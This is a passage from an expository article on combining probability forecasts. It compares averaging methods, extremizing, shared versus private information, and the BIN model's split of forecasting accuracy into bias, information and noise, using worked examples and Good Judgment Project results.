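The median helps to distinguish these two effects. If half the forecasters are above 0.95 and half below, the median is 0.95 whatever the scale, so compression doesn't affect it. Baron and colleagues say that the mean of the log odds, described below, arguably avoids compression too. But the mean, the median and the mean of the log odds are all too cautious when forecasters are cautious because they lack information. In principle, then, a median too close to one half is a sign of dispersed information, and a mean that is even closer is a sign of noise as well. In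 practice, an ordinary shared bias, such as a habit of overestimating unlikely events, can also make the median too cautious.

### Five forecasts on different scales

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives one formula that covers the simple average, the probit average and a third average, which is taken on the logarithms of the odds. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. Averaging the logarithms gives the same answer as the geometric mean of the odds, which is the Kth root of the product of the K forecasters' odds.

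Like the median, a trimmed mean limits the influence of unusual forecasts. It drops a chosen share of the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. With five forecasts, for example, it can drop the highest and the lowest and average the middle three.

The table applies all of these to forecasts of 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. It then repeats the calculation with one forecast changed.

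| Aggregator | Original five forecasts | With 0.9999 in place of 0.99 | With 0.01 in place of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probit average | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

For the original forecasts, the simple average is the closest to one half, and trimming moves it part of the way toward the median. When the most confident forecaster raises their forecast from 0.99 to 0.9999, the simple average hardly moves, but the geometric mean of odds rises from 0.91 to 0.96. A forecast of exactly 1 would cause a worse problem because its odds and probit value are both infinite. Satopää, Salikhov and their co-authors therefore changed forecasts of 0 and 1 to 0.01 and 0.99 in their study of aggregators.

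In the last column, one strong dissenter lowers the simple average, the probit average and the geometric mean of odds by at least 0.12 but leaves the trimmed mean and the median unchanged. The trimmed mean and the median are therefore better if the dissenter misread the question, but much worse if the dissenter is the only forecaster who has heard the latest news.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the simple average because one unreliable source can have an unlimited effect on an average of log odds. In its example, one expert gives an event a probability of 1%, and the other gives either 0.01% or 0.0000001%. The simple average is about 0.5% in both cases. Averaging the log odds gives about 0.1% in the first case and 0.0003% in the second. According to the essay, if the event would be a disaster, the possibility that the first expert has good grounds for 1% matters much more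 than how close to zero the second expert's estimate is.

The opposing argument is that the second expert may know something. If so, the difference between one in ten thousand and one in a billion is real evidence, and the simple average discards nearly all of it. The geometric mean of odds therefore suits a crowd whose extreme forecasts usually reflect knowledge, while the simple average or the median is safer when they usually reflect overconfidence. It takes a record of past questions, rather than one set of forecasts, to tell which kind of crowd it is.

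### Why the pull looks like upward bias when events are rare

A pull toward one half raises low probabilities and lowers high ones, so it may not produce any overall bias across a balanced set of questions. Real sets of questions are often unbalanced. In their analysis of the geopolitical tournaments, Satopää, Salikhov and their co-authors adjusted every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, such as Serbia becoming a candidate for EU membership. Positive bias then means overestimating change. If most such changes are unlikely, most of the correct probabilities are below one half, and the pull raises most of the forecasts.

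Suppose the correct probability is 0.05 on 90% of the questions and 0.95 on the rest. The events then happen 14% of the time. With the same noise as before, the simple average of a large crowd approaches 0.12 on the unlikely events and 0.88 on the likely ones. The overall mean is 0.20, an upward bias of 0.06, even though no forecaster has a special tendency to expect change. If the researchers had asked whether the status quo would last, the same crowd would have had a downward bias of 0.06.

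If half of the right answers were 0.05 and half were 0.95, the measured bias would be zero, but each averaged forecast would be 0.07 too close to one half. These errors would lower the covariance between forecasts and outcomes from 0.20 to 0.17, which counts as lost information in the formula from the coin game.

For rare events, the two reasons for extremizing can also lead to opposite adjustments. Compression of the scale pulls forecasts toward one half, but people who lack evidence have reason to stay close to the base rate, which may be far lower. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* therefore defines extremizing as a move away from the base rate. If the base rate is 0.1 and the average forecast is 0.2, correcting for compression lowers the forecast, while correcting for the forecasters' caution raises it.

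## Information: what an average keeps and what it fails to combine

Whether averaging loses information depends on what "information" means. The word has at least three meanings, and Satopää and colleagues used only one of them when they concluded that a probit average preserves information.

### Three meanings of information

In the coin game, information was the covariance between forecasts and outcomes. Averaging has a simple effect on it. The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so

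covariance of the average with the outcome = average of the members' covariances with the outcome.

If we measure information by a forecast's covariance with the outcome, an average forecast has exactly as much information as its members have on average. This holds for any forecasts, good or bad, as long as we measure covariance on the scale used for averaging.

The average can still contain less information than the best-informed member's forecast. Suppose one forecaster sees the first of the two tosses and says 0 or 0.5, while another sees nothing and always says 0.25. Their average is 0.125 or 0.375. Its covariance with the outcome is 0.031, halfway between the informed forecaster's 0.0625 and the other's zero. Its Brier score is 0.141, which is better than the mean of the two forecasters' scores (0.156) but worse than the informed forecaster's 0.125.

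A second meaning of information is discrimination, or how well forecasts separate occasions when the event happens from those when it doesn't. Someone who says 0.1 before every dry day and 0.2 before every wet day is badly calibrated but discriminates perfectly, and anyone who knew of the habit could tell from the forecast whether the day would be wet or dry. We measure discrimination by replacing each forecast with the frequency of the event when the forecaster says that number, then taking the variance of these frequencies.

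Information can also mean pooled knowledge, which is everything that the members of the crowd know between them.

Covariance and discrimination are equal for a single calibrated forecaster, but they differ when calibrated forecasters who know different things average their forecasts.

### Two forecasters who see different tosses

Suppose that one forecaster sees the first toss and another sees the second. Both reason correctly, so neither has any bias or noise.

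| Tosses | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Average | Two heads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Heads, tails | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | No |
| Tails, heads | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | No |
| Tails, tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Each row is equally likely, which gives the following figures.

| Forecast | Covariance with outcome | Variance | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
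| Either forecaster alone | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Simple average | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.1875 | 0.094 |
| Pooled knowledge | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 |

Averaging lowered the Brier score from 0.125 to 0.094, although there was no noise to remove. The variance of the forecasts halved while their covariance with the outcome stayed the same, which always improves the score. The first section's formula defines noise as the variance minus the covariance, which is −0.031 for this average. An amount of random error can't be negative, but anyone who applied the formula mechanically would still attribute the whole improvement to noise reduction.

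A simple average of forecasts has the same covariance with the outcome as its members do on average, but a lower variance, unless the forecasts all move together. So a fall in variance with covariance unchanged isn't enough to show that the forecasters were making random errors, or that averaging works by removing them.

The diversity prediction theorem gives the same result. The two forecasts differ by 0.5 in half the rounds, and in those rounds each is 0.25 from the average. The expected squared distance over all rounds is therefore 0.031, which is the whole gain from averaging. The theorem holds whether people disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different evidence.

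The average also contains more information than its Brier score suggests. It is 0.5 only when both tosses are heads, so a rule that turned 0.5 into 1 and anything lower into 0 would make a perfect forecast every time. (One such rule is to multiply the average by four, subtract one, and replace a negative result with zero.) The average's discrimination is therefore 0.1875, the highest possible. The average keeps both forecasters' knowledge, but its probabilities are not nearly extreme enough.

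The rule works only for someone who knows that the forecasters saw different tosses. If both had seen the first toss, they would always agree, and an average of 0.5 would be the right forecast. The rule would change that 0.5 to 1 and be wrong half the time, doubling the Brier score from 0.125 to 0.25.

Averaging can also permanently lose information. Two forecasters might give probabilities of 0 and 0.6 on one question, and both give 0.3 on another. The average is 0.3 in both cases. If the forecasters are calibrated, the first event is impossible and the second is quite possible, but no later adjustment of the average can recover that difference.

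### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious

The coin game is an instance of a general theorem that the statisticians Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010. If two or more calibrated probability forecasts sometimes differ, any weighted average of them with fixed positive weights is uncalibrated. The average is underconfident, meaning that it stays too close to the base rate.

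The reason takes only a few steps when the weights are equal. The variance of a calibrated forecast equals its covariance with the outcome, as it does for either forecaster in the table. The covariance of the average is therefore the mean of the members' variances. But the variance of the average is smaller than this, because

variance of the average = mean of the members' variances − expected disagreement,

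where disagreement is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. If the members ever disagree, the average has a smaller variance than covariance, so it can't be calibrated.

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the slope of the best straight line for predicting the outcome from the average. This slope must be greater than 1, which means the average moves in the right direction but not far enough. In the coin game the slope is 0.0625/0.031, or 2, so when the average rises by 0.1, the chance of two heads on that line rises by 0.2. The same inequality implies that an average of calibrated forecasts discriminates at least as well as its members do on average.

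*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extended the theorem from probabilities to any numerical forecasts, such as predictions of economic growth. It also proposed testing whether an aggregator collects information by checking that its forecasts vary at least as much as those of the most variable forecaster. Calibrated forecasts vary more when they are based on more evidence, so an aggregator that combined everyone's evidence would pass. A weighted average fails unless it gives all its weight to the most variable forecaster, or to others who always agree with them.

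Medians and trimmed means have the same problem. Satopää proved that, in practice, no aggregator can make full use of calibrated forecasts if it always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when forecasters disagree. The coin game shows roughly why. When the first forecaster says 0.5, the second says either 0.5 or 0, so an aggregator that stays between them is at most 0.5 and sometimes lower. Its forecasts in those rounds therefore average less than 0.5, which is too low because two heads come up in half of them.

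Satopää also gives an example in which the right answer sometimes lies at the edge of the range of forecasts. Two people forecast whether a die will land on an even number. One learns only whether it shows 1, and so says 0 if it does and 0.6 if it doesn't. The other learns only whether it shows 6, and says 1 if it does and 0.4 if it doesn't. When the die shows a 6, the second person knows the answer, but the average is only 0.8. Someone who saw both forecasts and understood where they came from would say 1.

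The average still scores at least as well as its members do on average, so none of this makes averaging harmful. The theorem applies only when the members are calibrated, and people's forecasts often aren't. An average of overconfident forecasts may be calibrated or still too confident.

### Mistakes or different evidence

In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää and colleagues contrast two explanations of why forecasters disagree. In the first, the measurement error framework, an event has a true probability and each forecaster perceives it with random error, as people might misread a thermometer. Forecasters then disagree because of these errors, and averaging their forecasts on the right scale is the natural way to reduce them.

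In the partial information framework, every forecast is the correct one given the evidence the forecaster used, so forecasters disagree only because they used different evidence. This can happen even when they have access to the same information. Two people may watch the same campaign speech, one attending to its content and the other to the audience. Someone who believes that the economy alone decides elections may read all the news but use only the economic figures.

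The coin game can illustrate both frameworks. Suppose that everyone in a large crowd sees the first toss, and that each person also sees a private, unrelated toss and wrongly believes that it counts. Each forecasts 1 if both are heads and 0 otherwise. When the first toss is heads, about half the crowd says 1 and half says 0, so the average is about 0.5, the correct probability given the first toss. The Brier score falls from 0.25 for an individual to 0.125 for the average, which is the best score possible with what these people know. The average of the two forecasters who saw different real tosses needed stretching, but stretching this crowd's average would make it less accurate.

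Satopää and colleagues favour the partial-information explanation. They object that the idea of a "true" probability is controversial, and that it is hard to believe forecasters all apply the same procedure to the same data and differ only through many small errors. This objection is persuasive for questions about world politics but weaker for simple estimates, such as those in the Dutch casino contests. Players there gave different answers to the same question on different occasions, and new evidence can hardly explain all of that variation. Real crowds probably disagree for both reasons, so the BIN model has a term for each.

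You can't tell from the forecasts alone which explanation is right. In another example from Satopää and colleagues, a basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Somebody draws a coin at random, flips it and gets heads. A forecaster who sees this should put the probability of the two-headed coin at 2/3. If two forecasters both say 2/3 because they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw separate flips of the same coin, it should be 4/5. If ten forecasters each saw a separate flip land heads, it should be 0.999, but the average is 2/3 in all three cases.

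Knowing that the forecasters' evidence is independent isn't enough either. To fill in some numbers for another example from the same paper, suppose two doctors forecast whether patients will recover. Half the patients take drug A and, independently, half take drug B. One doctor knows only who took A, and the other only who took B. The table gives the chance of recovery under three assumptions about how the drugs work.

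| How the drugs work | Took both | Took only one | Took neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in combination | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Each helps separately | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| They interfere with each other | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

In all three rows, a doctor whose patient took the drug says 0.6, and a doctor whose patient didn't says 0.4. When both say 0.6, the right answer may be 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. Even a long list of the doctors' forecasts would look the same in each row, so telling the rows apart would require a record of which patients recovered.

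The combined probability also depends on the base rate. In the first section, one doctor had seen an MRI scan and the other a blood test, and both gave a patient a 0.9 chance of being healthy. If the errors of the two tests are unrelated and half of all such patients are healthy, the combined probability is about 0.99. But if 95% are healthy, each forecast of 0.9 is slightly below the base rate and so is weak evidence of illness, and the combined probability is about 0.81.

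### The weight of what everyone knows

Economists and accounting researchers often describe the problem as an average giving too much weight to what all the forecasters know. Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001), in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, showed this mathematically for forecasts of company earnings, which analysts base on both common information and private research.

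Suppose ten analysts forecast a company's earnings per share. They all see public reports that point to $1.00, and each has also made a private estimate that is as reliable as those reports. The private estimates average $1.20. Each analyst sensibly forecasts the midpoint between the public figure and their own estimate, so the average forecast is $1.10. Someone who had all eleven equally reliable estimates would average them and forecast about $1.18. The analysts' average is lower because it gives the public reports a weight of one half instead of one eleventh.

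Each analyst in this example is right to give the public figure half the weight, because each has only one other estimate to combine with it. The error comes from averaging the forecasts, which counts the same public figure ten times, as if it were ten separate pieces of evidence.

Adding analysts does not close the gap between the average forecast and the pooled answer. If a hundred private estimates averaged $1.20, the pooled answer would be almost $1.20, but the average forecast would still be $1.10. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) uses a model that also includes people who know only the public information. If half of the analysts in the example did no research of their own, the average would be about $1.05. Rilling calls the resulting error a bias because it does not shrink as the crowd grows. The forecasts share this error, but it need not be systematic, since public reports may be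 too low for one company and too high for the next.

Kim and his co-authors suggest correcting the latest average by adding a positive multiple of its most recent change. The example shows why this can work. If the analysts all forecast $1.00 before doing their research, the average has since risen by $0.10 because of their private findings. Adding another 0.82 times that rise gives $1.18. Another approach is to ask people what they expect others to say, as Palley and Soll (2019) propose in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*.

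There is evidence that the problem is real, though its size varies. Rilling reanalysed an experiment by Palley and Soll in which people estimated how often a biased coin lands heads. Each person saw one set of flips that everyone shared and another set of their own. The simple average had a typical error of 7.5 percentage points. Corrections for the shared flips reduced it by almost a third, to about 5.3.

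The improvement was much smaller for professional economists. Crowe (2010), in *Consensus Forecasts and Inefficient Information Aggregation*, studied growth forecasts for a range of countries and found that the average relied too heavily on older, public information. The individual economists were not irrational, but they seemed unaware of the problem. A simple adjustment reduced forecast errors by 5%. Economists may have little private information for averaging to lose, or a simple adjustment may recover only part of it.

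Satopää argues that the fault in averaging is better described as too little weight on private information than as too much weight on shared information. Suppose two analysts both know of a tax cut that will add 10 cents to a company's earnings. One also knows of a new factory worth 6 cents, and the other of a new contract worth 4. They forecast increases of 16 and 14 cents, which average 15, but the correct total is 20. The average includes the full value of the tax cut, as it should, but only half the value of the factory and half the value of the contract.

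The two descriptions apply to different kinds of evidence. In the $1.18 example, the public and private figures were estimates of the same quantity and their weights had to add up to one, so giving one too little weight meant giving the other too much. The tax cut, factory and contract have separate effects that should be added together.

Someone who sees only the forecasts of 16 and 14 can't tell how much of each comes from the tax cut. Adding them gives 30, which counts the tax cut twice. The best compromise is to scale up the average, which overcounts the shared news somewhat but undercounts the private news less than the plain average does. If shared and private news vary equally from one company to the next, Satopää's formula gives a multiplier of 4/3. Here that happens to produce the right answer, 20, but in other cases it would be too high or too low.

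In an example like this, a simple average gives each fact a weight equal to the share of forecasters who know it. If only one person in a crowd of fifty knows about the factory, the factory raises the average by a fiftieth of what it should. An average therefore works best when everyone knows mostly the same things. Satopää uses this to explain why the crowd did so well with Galton's ox, which all the visitors could see. The Good Judgment Project, by contrast, asked questions that required specialist knowledge, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. There the average was underconfident. The explanation is plausible, but noise also pulls averaged probabilities toward one half, so underconfidence alone doesn't prove that the forecasters knew different things.

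## The model that separates bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues built the BIN model to explain why some forecasters are more accurate than others. It uses outcomes as well as forecasts to distinguish people's mistakes from differences in their evidence. The model treats each forecast as the visible result of a hidden signal, and its equations determine how taking a probit average changes bias, information and noise.

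### From signals to a stated probability

In the model, Z* is the sum of everything, past and future, that pushes an event toward happening or away from it. Z* has a normal distribution with mean μ* and variance 1. The event happens if Z* is above zero, so the base rate is Φ(μ*). For example, half of such events happen if μ* is 0, and about 21% happen if μ* is −0.81.

A forecaster picks up some of the relevant signals and mistakes some irrelevant ones for evidence. The total of these signals, Z, also has a normal distribution, and three numbers describe it:

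- bias: μ = mean of Z − mean of Z*
- information: γ = covariance of Z and Z*
- noise: δ = variance of Z − γ

These are the components of the coin game, but on a scale without limits. Information runs from 0 to 1. Noise starts at 0 and has no maximum, and a value of 1 means the forecaster uses as many irrelevant signals as there are relevant signals in total. A fourth number, ρ, is the covariance between two forecasters' signals. It rises when the forecasters share relevant signals, irrelevant signals or both.

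The forecaster must turn Z into a probability. Someone who believes that Z is free of bias and noise will think of Z* as Z plus the relevant signals they haven't seen. That unseen part has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 − γ, so the forecaster states the probability

p = Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)).

More information makes the divisor smaller and the forecast more extreme.

Satopää and colleagues tested the model on simulated forecasters who resemble the untrained participants in the geopolitical tournaments. The base rate was 0.21, and the forecasters had a bias of 0.50, information of 0.20, noise of 1.00 and a covariance of 0.05. If one forecaster's signals add up to 1, the forecast is Φ(1/√0.8), or 0.87.

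### Why forecasters must be unaware of their errors

A forecaster who knew the size of their own bias and noise would correct for them. In the example, they would subtract the bias, discount most of what remained and forecast 0.27 instead of 0.87.

Corrections like this would make the model useless by hiding the errors it is meant to measure. Satopää and colleagues show that the corrected forecasts would look exactly like those of an unbiased, noise-free person with information of γ²/(γ + δ). For example, someone with information of 0.4 and noise of 0.4 would be indistinguishable from someone with information of 0.2 and no noise, no matter how much data were collected.

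The model therefore assumes that forecasters believe their bias and noise are zero. Satopää and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that the Brier score rewards honesty. People who want a good score will remove any error they know about, so they must be unaware of any error that remains.

This is reasonable if forecasters want the best expected score, but some may have wanted to win instead. About ten days before questions closed, the superforecasters' average forecast fell below the base rate, and they became more biased than ordinary teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were gambling on forecasts of zero to reach the top of the rankings. In the model, such a gamble counts as an error of judgment.

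The model also makes three statistical assumptions. The hidden signals are normally distributed. Forecasters in the same group are exchangeable, so they have the same expected bias, information and noise, and every pair has the same covariance. Questions are independent and share the same parameters.

The Bayesian fitting procedure starts by treating all parameter values as equally plausible, then narrows them down with the data. In 1,000 simulated data sets of 100 questions each, the typical error in the estimates was always below 0.14 and usually below 0.05.

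### What the equations imply for a probit average

The following derivation from the model uses no forecasting data. For K forecasters from one group, each forecast on the probit scale is the forecaster's signal Z divided by √(1 − γ), which is the same for everyone. The probit average is therefore Φ(Z̄/√(1 − γ)), where Z̄ is the mean of the K signals. This is the formula for one person's forecast with Z̄ in place of Z.

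The mean of Z̄ equals the mean of a single Z, so the bias is still μ. The covariance of Z̄ with Z* is the average of the members' covariances, so the information is still γ. Only the variance changes, to (γ + δ)/K + (1 − 1/K)ρ. Subtracting γ from it gives

noise of the probit average = ρ − γ + (γ + δ − ρ)/K.

If all forecasters see the same relevant signals and add independent noise, ρ equals γ and the formula becomes δ/K. This is the familiar special case, in which noise is inversely proportional to the number of forecasters. If forecasters also share irrelevant signals, ρ is larger than γ, and the noise never falls below ρ − γ. If they have different evidence, ρ can be smaller than γ, in which case the noise of a large enough crowd is negative.

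The simulated forecasters are an example of the last case. The table uses their information, noise and covariance. For the Brier scores, it also assumes a base rate of one half and no bias. These assumptions keep the formula short and don't affect the second and third columns.

| Forecasters | Noise of the probit average | Squared correlation of Z̄ with Z* | Brier score of the probit average | Brier score after the best rescaling |
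|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.307 | 0.245 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.230 | 0.227 |
| 10 | −0.035 | 0.24 | 0.212 | 0.211 |
| 75 | −0.135 | 0.61 | 0.193 | 0.145 |

The noise turns negative at eight forecasters, which is a sign of underconfidence rather than random error, as it was for the two forecasters who saw different coin tosses. When 75 of these forecasters have a probit average of 0.55, the right forecast is 0.71.

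As in the coin example, removing random error can't account for the whole improvement in the table. A single forecaster with no noise would score 0.218, while the average of 75 noisy ones scores 0.193. The extra gain comes from combining different evidence, although it counts as noise reduction under the model's definitions.

The result for information is just as odd, because information by the model's definition is 0.20 in every row while the squared correlation with Z* rises from 0.03 to 0.61. The squared correlation measures how much someone who understood the forecasters' errors could learn from the average. That person would learn as much from the average of 75 of these forecasters as from one unbiased, noise-free forecaster with information of 0.61.

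That person also couldn't learn more by looking at the 75 forecasts separately. The forecasters are exchangeable, so the best estimate of Z* must weight their signals equally and therefore depends only on Z̄. The probit average keeps all the information in the forecasts about Z*. It only needs to be shifted to remove the bias and rescaled to correct its confidence to become the best possible forecast.

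In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää and colleagues derive the size of this correction for forecasters who have no bias or noise, when the base rate is one half. The correction is a fixed multiplier on the probit scale. Suppose two people each have 30% of all the relevant information and both say 0.70. If they have the same evidence, the best combined forecast is also 0.70. If they share half of their evidence, it is 0.77, and if they share none, it is 0.92. The multiplier depends on how much the forecasters know and how much of it they share, so anyone applying it has to estimate or assume both.

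For the probit average, the strong claim that averaging removes only noise therefore follows mostly from arithmetic. Averaging would leave bias and information unchanged in any data that fit the model, whatever the forecasters were like. Researchers need real forecasts to learn how much noise people have, how much their signals overlap, and so how much averaging helps. The simple average of probabilities, by contrast, adds bias that depends on how widely the forecasts spread.

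### When the fitted model meets negative noise

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää and colleagues apply the model to an aggregator by treating it as a separate group. An average is an exact function of its members' forecasts, which would make the estimation fail, so they first add a little random noise to every forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the probit scale.

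The same article includes a simulated forecaster whose noise causes underconfidence, because the irrelevant signals tend to cancel the relevant ones. But the standard model doesn't allow a negative noise parameter. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) also restrict it to values above zero in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*.

If the true value is negative, some other estimate has to be wrong. For the average of 75 simulated forecasters, the model's best fit would set the noise to zero. It could then reproduce the average's narrow spread only by lowering the information, from 0.20 to about 0.08, or to about 0.11 with the extra random noise. A reader of these results would conclude that averaging had destroyed about half of the information, although the average reveals far more about the outcome than any member's forecast does. (This calculation fits the average by itself.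 Fitting it jointly with its members would spread the mismatch over more parameters, so the direction of the error is more certain than its size.)

Whether this happens with real forecasters depends on whether ρ is smaller than γ. Satopää and colleagues say that the covariances are "not of direct interest" and discuss them in a supplement, so we can't tell from the article's main tables. The other estimates only limit the range of possible values for ρ. In one comparison, the estimates for untrained forecasters are 0.32 for γ and 1.02 for δ. No squared correlation can exceed 1, so in a large crowd ρ must be at least γ², or 0.10. ρ also can't exceed the variance of a single signal, 1.34. The noise left in the average of a very large crowd could therefore be anything from −0.22 to 1.02.

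Estimates of ρ may also be less reliable than the others. The guide to the model's software on CRAN, R's public package archive, includes a simulated example with two groups. The estimates of bias and information match the true values almost exactly. But the estimates of ρ are 0.03 and 0.15, while the true values are 0.05 and 0.20, both outside the 95% intervals. This is a single run, so the shortfall may be due to chance, but an error in ρ matters a great deal for averages.

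### Dividing a difference in Brier scores

Once the model has estimates for two groups, it can calculate how much each component contributes to the difference in their scores. The obvious method is to change one component at a time from the first group's value to the second's and see how the expected score changes, but each component's contribution then depends on the order in which the components are changed.

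Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with events that happen half the time. One group has no information and unlimited noise, so its members say 0 or 1 at random and score 0.5. The other group is always right and scores 0. Removing the first group's noise lowers its score from 0.5 to 0.25, because its members now always say 0.5. Adding perfect information then lowers it from 0.25 to 0, so noise and information contribute equally. But adding the information first leaves the score at 0.5, because with unlimited noise the forecasts are still random. Removing the noise then accounts for the whole improvement.

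The model averages each component's contribution over all possible orders, of which there are six when bias changes too. The results are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its members. In the example, the share for noise is 0.375 and the share for information is 0.125. The shares always add up to the total difference, but each one includes part of the benefit that a component produces only in combination with the others.

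### Training, teams and superforecasters

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts that members of the Good Judgment Project made 30 days before each question was resolved. The project had randomly assigned people to receive probability training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The superforecasters had earned their places, so comparisons with them also reflect differences between the people themselves. The comparisons used between 87 and 191 questions about whether the status quo would change, which it did in about one in five cases.

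| Comparison | Bias | Information | Noise | Actual Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals → trained individuals | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.70 | 0.21 → 0.19 |
| Untrained individuals → untrained teams | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.21 → 0.32 | 1.07 → 0.74 | 0.22 → 0.18 |
| Trained individuals → trained teams | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.45 | 0.77 → 0.54 | 0.19 → 0.14 |
| Trained teams → superforecasters | 0.22 → −0.09 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.28 | 0.14 → 0.08 |
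| Untrained individuals → superforecasters | 0.36 → −0.09 | 0.32 → 0.60 | 1.02 → 0.28 | 0.19 → 0.08 |

The scores in the team rows belong to individual members, who made their own forecasts after discussing the questions.

A bias of 0.36 means that untrained individuals forecast as though change happened 32% of the time, when the true rate was about 20%. The superforecasters' small negative bias may be zero, since its 95% interval runs from −0.30 to 0.12.

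Noise made the largest contribution in every row. The training course warned people about judgmental biases such as neglecting base rates, but it lowered the expected score of those who worked alone by 6.2% through less noise and by only 0.8% through less bias. Superforecasters' expected score was lower than that of untrained individuals by 23.5% through less noise, 15.0% through less bias and 8.1% through more information. These results suggest that superforecasters owed more to consistency than to finding clues that others missed, the skill that earlier work had emphasised.

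The estimates depend on the set of questions. Untrained individuals appear in three rows that cover different sets, and their estimated information is 0.34 in one row and 0.21 in another. That difference is about as large as the effect of putting people in teams.

Eliminating noise would lower Brier scores by about half, and this result has drawn more attention to noise than any other. In Satopää and colleagues' six comparisons, noise accounted for 49% to 56% of the gap between the first group's accuracy and perfect accuracy, bias for 17% to 35% and missing information for 15% to 27%.

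These are Shapley values, though, so they don't measure the effect of removing noise alone. According to the model's formula and the estimates for untrained individuals in the last row, removing only noise would cut their expected Brier score from 0.245 to 0.148. That is a reduction of 40%, compared with a Shapley share of 55%. Perfect information alone would slightly raise the score, to 0.249, because forecasters who think they know everything, and are unaware of their noise, always say 0 or 1. Noise is still the most damaging component by this measure, but "half" overstates the benefit of removing it alone.

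### How well the model fits real forecasts

The same calculation gives expected scores of 0.245 for untrained individuals and 0.130 for superforecasters, but they actually scored 0.19 and 0.08. The model makes both groups look less accurate than they were, though it gets the difference between them right, at about 0.11. Turtel and colleagues applied the model to language models and also found that it tracked improvements fairly well. The implied improvements differed from the observed ones by one to two percentage points of the starting score.

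One possible cause is the assumption that signals are normally distributed. In this study, Satopää and colleagues replaced forecasts of exactly 0 with 0.0001, which becomes −3.72 on the probit scale. A forecast of 0 is perfect if the event doesn't happen, but such an extreme value widens the spread of the signals. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, a wider spread also makes forecasts that are far too high more likely under the model, and the estimated noise goes up.

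Satopää and colleagues tested this assumption by simulating signals from a distribution with more extreme values than the normal one. The model still recovered the true parameters with reasonable accuracy. This suggests that it can handle extreme values on both sides, but is weaker evidence that it can handle many forecasts clustered at one end of the scale.

Their check on independence is stronger. For more than 1,200 pairs of questions in each experimental condition, they correlated people's forecasts on one question with their forecasts on the other. The average correlation was 0.12, and 97% of the correlations were within the range where the model was reliable in their simulations. They warn that forecasts of related economic indicators would probably fail this test.

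Exchangeability is plainly false, since some people know more than others. This may not matter much for comparing groups, because the estimates describe a group's average. It matters more for aggregation, because the proof that a probit average keeps all the information in the forecasts depends on exchangeability. If some members know more or make less noise, giving them more weight can produce a better forecast. Giving each person their own parameters would be more realistic, but the estimates would have to be logically consistent. For example, two people who each know more than half of everything relevant must share some knowledge. Enforcing such constraints for a large crowd is computationally hard.

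A more general worry is that noise is whatever remains after the model has accounted for information, so anything the model gets wrong may be counted as noise. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge this risk but point out that versions of the model without noise or without bias fitted the tournament data worse, so both seem necessary. They also note that noise fell under training, teamwork and selection, which makes the reduction less likely to be an accident of one comparison.

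They also ran a small experiment in which they directly varied bias, information and noise. People watched computer programs play a repeated game of cooperating or defecting, then forecast how play would continue. One group saw about twice as many rounds as the control group, which gave it more information. For a second group, the researchers added noise by changing three moves at random, whether from cooperation to defection or the reverse. For a third, they added bias by changing cooperation to defection but never the reverse. The model correctly detected each change.

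The experiment shows that the model can detect random error when researchers create it. But, as Satopää and colleagues say, the model also classifies some systematic errors as noise. They count overconfidence as noise and reserve "bias" for forecasts that are too high or too low overall. For example, forecasters with information of 0.20 and no randomness might double every forecast on the probit scale, saying 0.69 when they should say 0.60 and 0.95 when they should say 0.80. If the base rate is one half, the model would estimate their information at 0.36 and their noise at 0.28, as much as it found in superforecasters. Training could teach these people to exaggerate less. But if they all had the same evidence, their forecasts would be identical, and averaging them would remove none of that noise.

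## Aggregators that try to do more than average

Forecasts alone don't show how much evidence the forecasters share. To combine their evidence properly, an aggregator needs something else, such as an assumption about the crowd, a record of past questions, a second answer from each forecaster, or money to trade with. Aggregators that need past forecasts with known outcomes are called supervised, and the others unsupervised.

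### Extremizing

The usual formula for extremizing multiplies the average log odds by a factor a:

log odds of the result = a × average log odds.

Suppose the average log odds correspond to a probability of 0.70, or odds of 2.33. Setting a = 2 doubles the log odds, which squares the odds, giving 5.44, or a probability of 0.84.

The right factor depends on how much the forecasters' evidence differs. In the earlier example of a fair coin and a two-headed coin, each forecaster who sees one flip land heads gives odds of 2 to 1 that the coin is two-headed. Each additional head doubles the odds, so the right factor is the number of different flips the group saw.

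| Different flips seen by the ten forecasters | Average forecast | Right factor | Right combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.80 |
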